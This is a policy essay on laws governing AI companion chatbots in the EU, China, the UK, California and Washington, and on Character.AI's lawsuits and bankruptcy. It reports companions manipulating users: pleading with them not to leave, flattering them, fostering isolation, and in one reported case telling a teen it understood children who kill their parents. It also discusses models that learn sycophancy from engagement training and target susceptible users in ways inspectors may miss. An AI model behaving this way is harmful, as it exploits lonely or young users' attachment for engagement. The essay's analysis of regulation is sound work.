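The EU's ban on manipulation also protects adults. It covers "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" that materially distort a person's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Most studies of companions have found small average effects, which would be hard to fit within that definition, though a severe individual case might meet it.

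According to Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services*, five Chinese government agencies issued measures in April 2026 that include a design requirement in Article 10. For minors, the measures prohibit content that could trigger extreme emotional responses or promote harmful habits. Duball's *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* reports that providers are liable if they do not comply. A jealous companion that upsets a 15-year-old could break the rule on emotional responses even if it never mentions sex or self-harm.

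Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 mainly concerns illegal content and content harmful to children, not engagement. In 2024 the regulator, Ofcom, said the Act covers chatbots that users create and share with others. As passed, the Act therefore applies more clearly to apps that offer many user-made characters than to apps that offer a single companion made by the company.

### Leaving

SB 243 has no rule about how a companion responds to a goodbye. Washington's definition might cover a plea to stay, since it could "prolong an emotional relationship". But a company could argue that "before you go, one more thing" prolongs only a conversation. That reply was the most effective in De Freitas's experiment and put people off the app the least.

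In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules that would bar providers of emotional companionship from obstructing users who want to leave. Providers would have to stop promptly when a user asked to leave, whether with a button or a keyword. A draft is not binding, but it shows that a regulator can write a rule about how users leave without banning affection. The rule would limit both companions' attempts to keep users from leaving and the extra time users spend as a result.

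### Limits for minors

Keeping minors off companion apps would protect them from all three parts of the pattern, but leave the design unchanged for adults. In October 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed AB 1064, which would have kept children from using any companion foreseeably capable of specified harms. According to DLA Piper (2025), he thought the bill was so broad that it might amount to a ban on children's use of conversational bots, and he promised to work on another law in 2026.

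Newsom signed that law, SB 1119, on 10 September 2026. It is known as Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide after confiding in ChatGPT. Eichen and Leong explain in *Adam's Law* (2026) that companies must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors. This closes a gap in SB 243, whose duties towards children apply only if the company knows that a user is a minor, so a company could avoid them by not finding out.

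As proposed, SB 1119 and a linked bill also required yearly risk assessments and measures against sycophancy and isolation, according to the office of Senator Padilla, who wrote SB 1119. Sycophancy and isolation closely match the second and third parts of the pattern. But the legislature amended SB 1119 several times, so the proposal is weak evidence of what the final law requires.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

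In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, ordered seven companies to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions. The companies were Alphabet, Character.AI's parent company, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The commission asked how they make money from user engagement, how they develop and approve characters, and how they test for harm before and after release.

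The answers to these questions could reveal evidence that outsiders cannot get, such as whether a company tested two versions of a companion and kept the clingier one because more users came back. However, the commission used a power meant for general studies, which need not lead to an accusation. Its similar study of social media companies began in December 2020 and produced a report in September 2024. At that pace, a report on companions would appear in mid-2029.

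### Character.AI

Lawsuits changed Character.AI, one of the best-known companion apps, before any companion law took effect. Two former Google employees launched the app in 2021. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company, alleging that it was responsible for the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. Other families alleged that its characters had sent their children sexual content or encouraged suicide, self-harm or violence. *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), a CNN report published by Egypt Independent, says that the company agreed to settle five cases, including Garcia's, early in 2026. Because of the settlements, no court decided in those cases whether the app's design had caused the harm.

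Another claim concerned isolation. A 17-year-old in Texas told a character that his parents were trying to limit his time with it. According to the July analysis of SB 243, the character reportedly replied that it sometimes wasn't surprised to read about children who kill their parents after years of abuse.

Character.AI added pop-ups that direct users to mental health resources. In October 2025 it announced that it would ban users under 18 from back-and-forth conversations with its characters, although they could still create one-off stories and videos. The ban went further than SB 243, which the governor had signed two weeks earlier.

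Character.ai filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to the court notice reproduced in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reported that the company's chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". This explanation does not show how much the lawsuits contributed. The company also faced much larger competitors, and it had announced about a year earlier that it would close its main product to teenagers.

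Character.AI chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC to take over its app, brand and AI models after an auction in December. Dent (2026) called the buyer a "mystery company" in *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand*. The company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), values the bid at over $32 million. The cash portion is $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney is to pay another $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property. Investors had once valued the business at $1 billion. The sale still needs the court's approval, and the hearing is due on 7 and 8 December.

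The buyer would also receive adult users' accounts and chat histories, though not those of users under 18. The attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia had set nine conditions for the sale. In *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, Rijo (2026) found none of them in the draft contract in November. The company says that it is not selling the data to a data buyer, and that it is moving the information so that people can keep using their accounts. Even so, a new owner may soon hold the chats of people who confided in a character under the current one.

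### Objections and replies

TechNet, a trade group, and its allies complained that SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot was too vague. They asked whether a chatbot that conducts a mock job interview meets "social needs". The Assembly committee replied that the term refers to the need for belonging, which friends, partners and relatives usually meet, and that people also become attached to general assistants. This answers the interview example well but is less helpful for a shop's chatbot that remembers its customers and chats about their holidays. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that Washington's law could reach many ordinary businesses as their bots become more conversational.

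Limits on a companion's praise or declarations of love raise free expression concerns because they restrict what a company may publish and what its users may read. In Garcia's case, a federal judge in Florida declined in May 2025 to hold, at that early stage, that the chatbot's output was protected speech. The case then settled without a final ruling on the question. Rules on coins, session lengths and notifications are easier to defend than rules on praise because they depend much less on what the companion says.

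Most of the American limits on engagement leave adults free to have a jealous or adoring companion if they want one. As a result, a lonely 40-year-old gets much less protection than a teenager with plenty of friends. A rule that applied only after a user had objected or said goodbye could protect adults without overriding their choices.

**Age checks and privacy.** TechNet also called age verification intrusive and costly. The committee replied that SB 243 required only a general warning that companions may not suit some minors. That was true in July 2025, but it doesn't answer the objection for Adam's Law, which requires companies to either check ages or treat adults like children. An identity check is also riskier on a companion app than in an online wine shop, because it could link a user's name to months of confessions. Character.AI's bankruptcy shows that such records can pass to a new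 owner. An age check that confirms only that a user is over 18 and keeps no documents would reduce the risk.

Restrictions could take away a source of comfort from lonely people who have few others. The California Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *SB 1119* (2026) accepts that companions can offer support, and Newsom vetoed AB 1064 partly over a similar concern that it could cut children off from useful tools. This is a strong objection to bans but a weak one to limits on manipulation. A housebound user could still talk to her companion every evening, and she would lose little if it stopped pleading with her to stay.

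**Enforcement.** SB 243 allows people injured by a violation to sue for at least $1,000 per violation. TechNet argued that a glitch that delayed a three-hour notice could expose a company to large claims, and wanted only the attorney general to enforce the law. If 10,000 users could each show an injury, their claims would total at least $10 million, but few people could show that a late notice injured them. Leaving enforcement to the attorney general would also let many smaller violations go unpunished.

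### Why a learned behaviour is harder to prohibit than a button

Linky gives users currency for turning on notifications. If a law banned this, an inspector could open the app and look for the offer, and the company could delete it. Pleas to stay would be harder to find and remove, because the model generates each one and may write something else next time.

If a companion pleads with users to stay in 2% of goodbyes, an inspector who says goodbye 20 times has about a 67% chance of seeing no pleas (0.98²⁰). With 200 goodbyes, the chance is about 2%. But an inspector could say goodbye thousands of times and still see none if the companion pleads only with users who seem dependent on it, much as some models in Williams and colleagues' experiments singled out susceptible users.

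Intent is another difficulty. As introduced, the Washington State Legislature's *HB 2225* covered excessive praise "designed to foster" attachment. If a model learned to flatter because flattered users kept talking, the company could say that nobody had designed the praise. The EU's ban partly avoids this problem because it covers techniques with either the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour, though they must still be "purposefully manipulative or deceptive". In California, the July analysis of SB 243 attributes such behaviour to training methods that put pleasant short-term interactions ahead of long-term well-being, but no version of the bill described there regulated training.

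Removing one behaviour without encouraging another is also hard. A company could train a companion never to say "please don't go", and the model might instead learn to mention a secret just as the user is leaving. If the law banned that too, the next version might ask an unusually interesting question. Eventually the law would have to ban behaviour that is indistinguishable from good conversation.

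A filter for pleas not to leave would also have to account for context. In the exchange quoted in the July analysis, Sewell Setzer's companion responded to his suicidal thoughts with "I won't let you hurt yourself, or leave me." Removing every such plea might have removed the part that opposed self-harm, but an exception for emergencies would have let through the part that bound him to the character.

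Washington's legislators made their bill more realistic by replacing a flat duty to "prohibit" manipulative techniques with a duty to take "reasonable measures". No company can guarantee that a model will never write something manipulative. But the weaker wording is enforceable only if someone decides what is reasonable. A regulator could require companies to test each new version with thousands of simulated goodbyes, including some from users who seem lonely or dependent, and to publish how often the replies discourage the user from leaving. It could also set a maximum rate and require an explanation when a new version scores worse than the last. The outside audits that California removed from SB 243 could have checked those figures.
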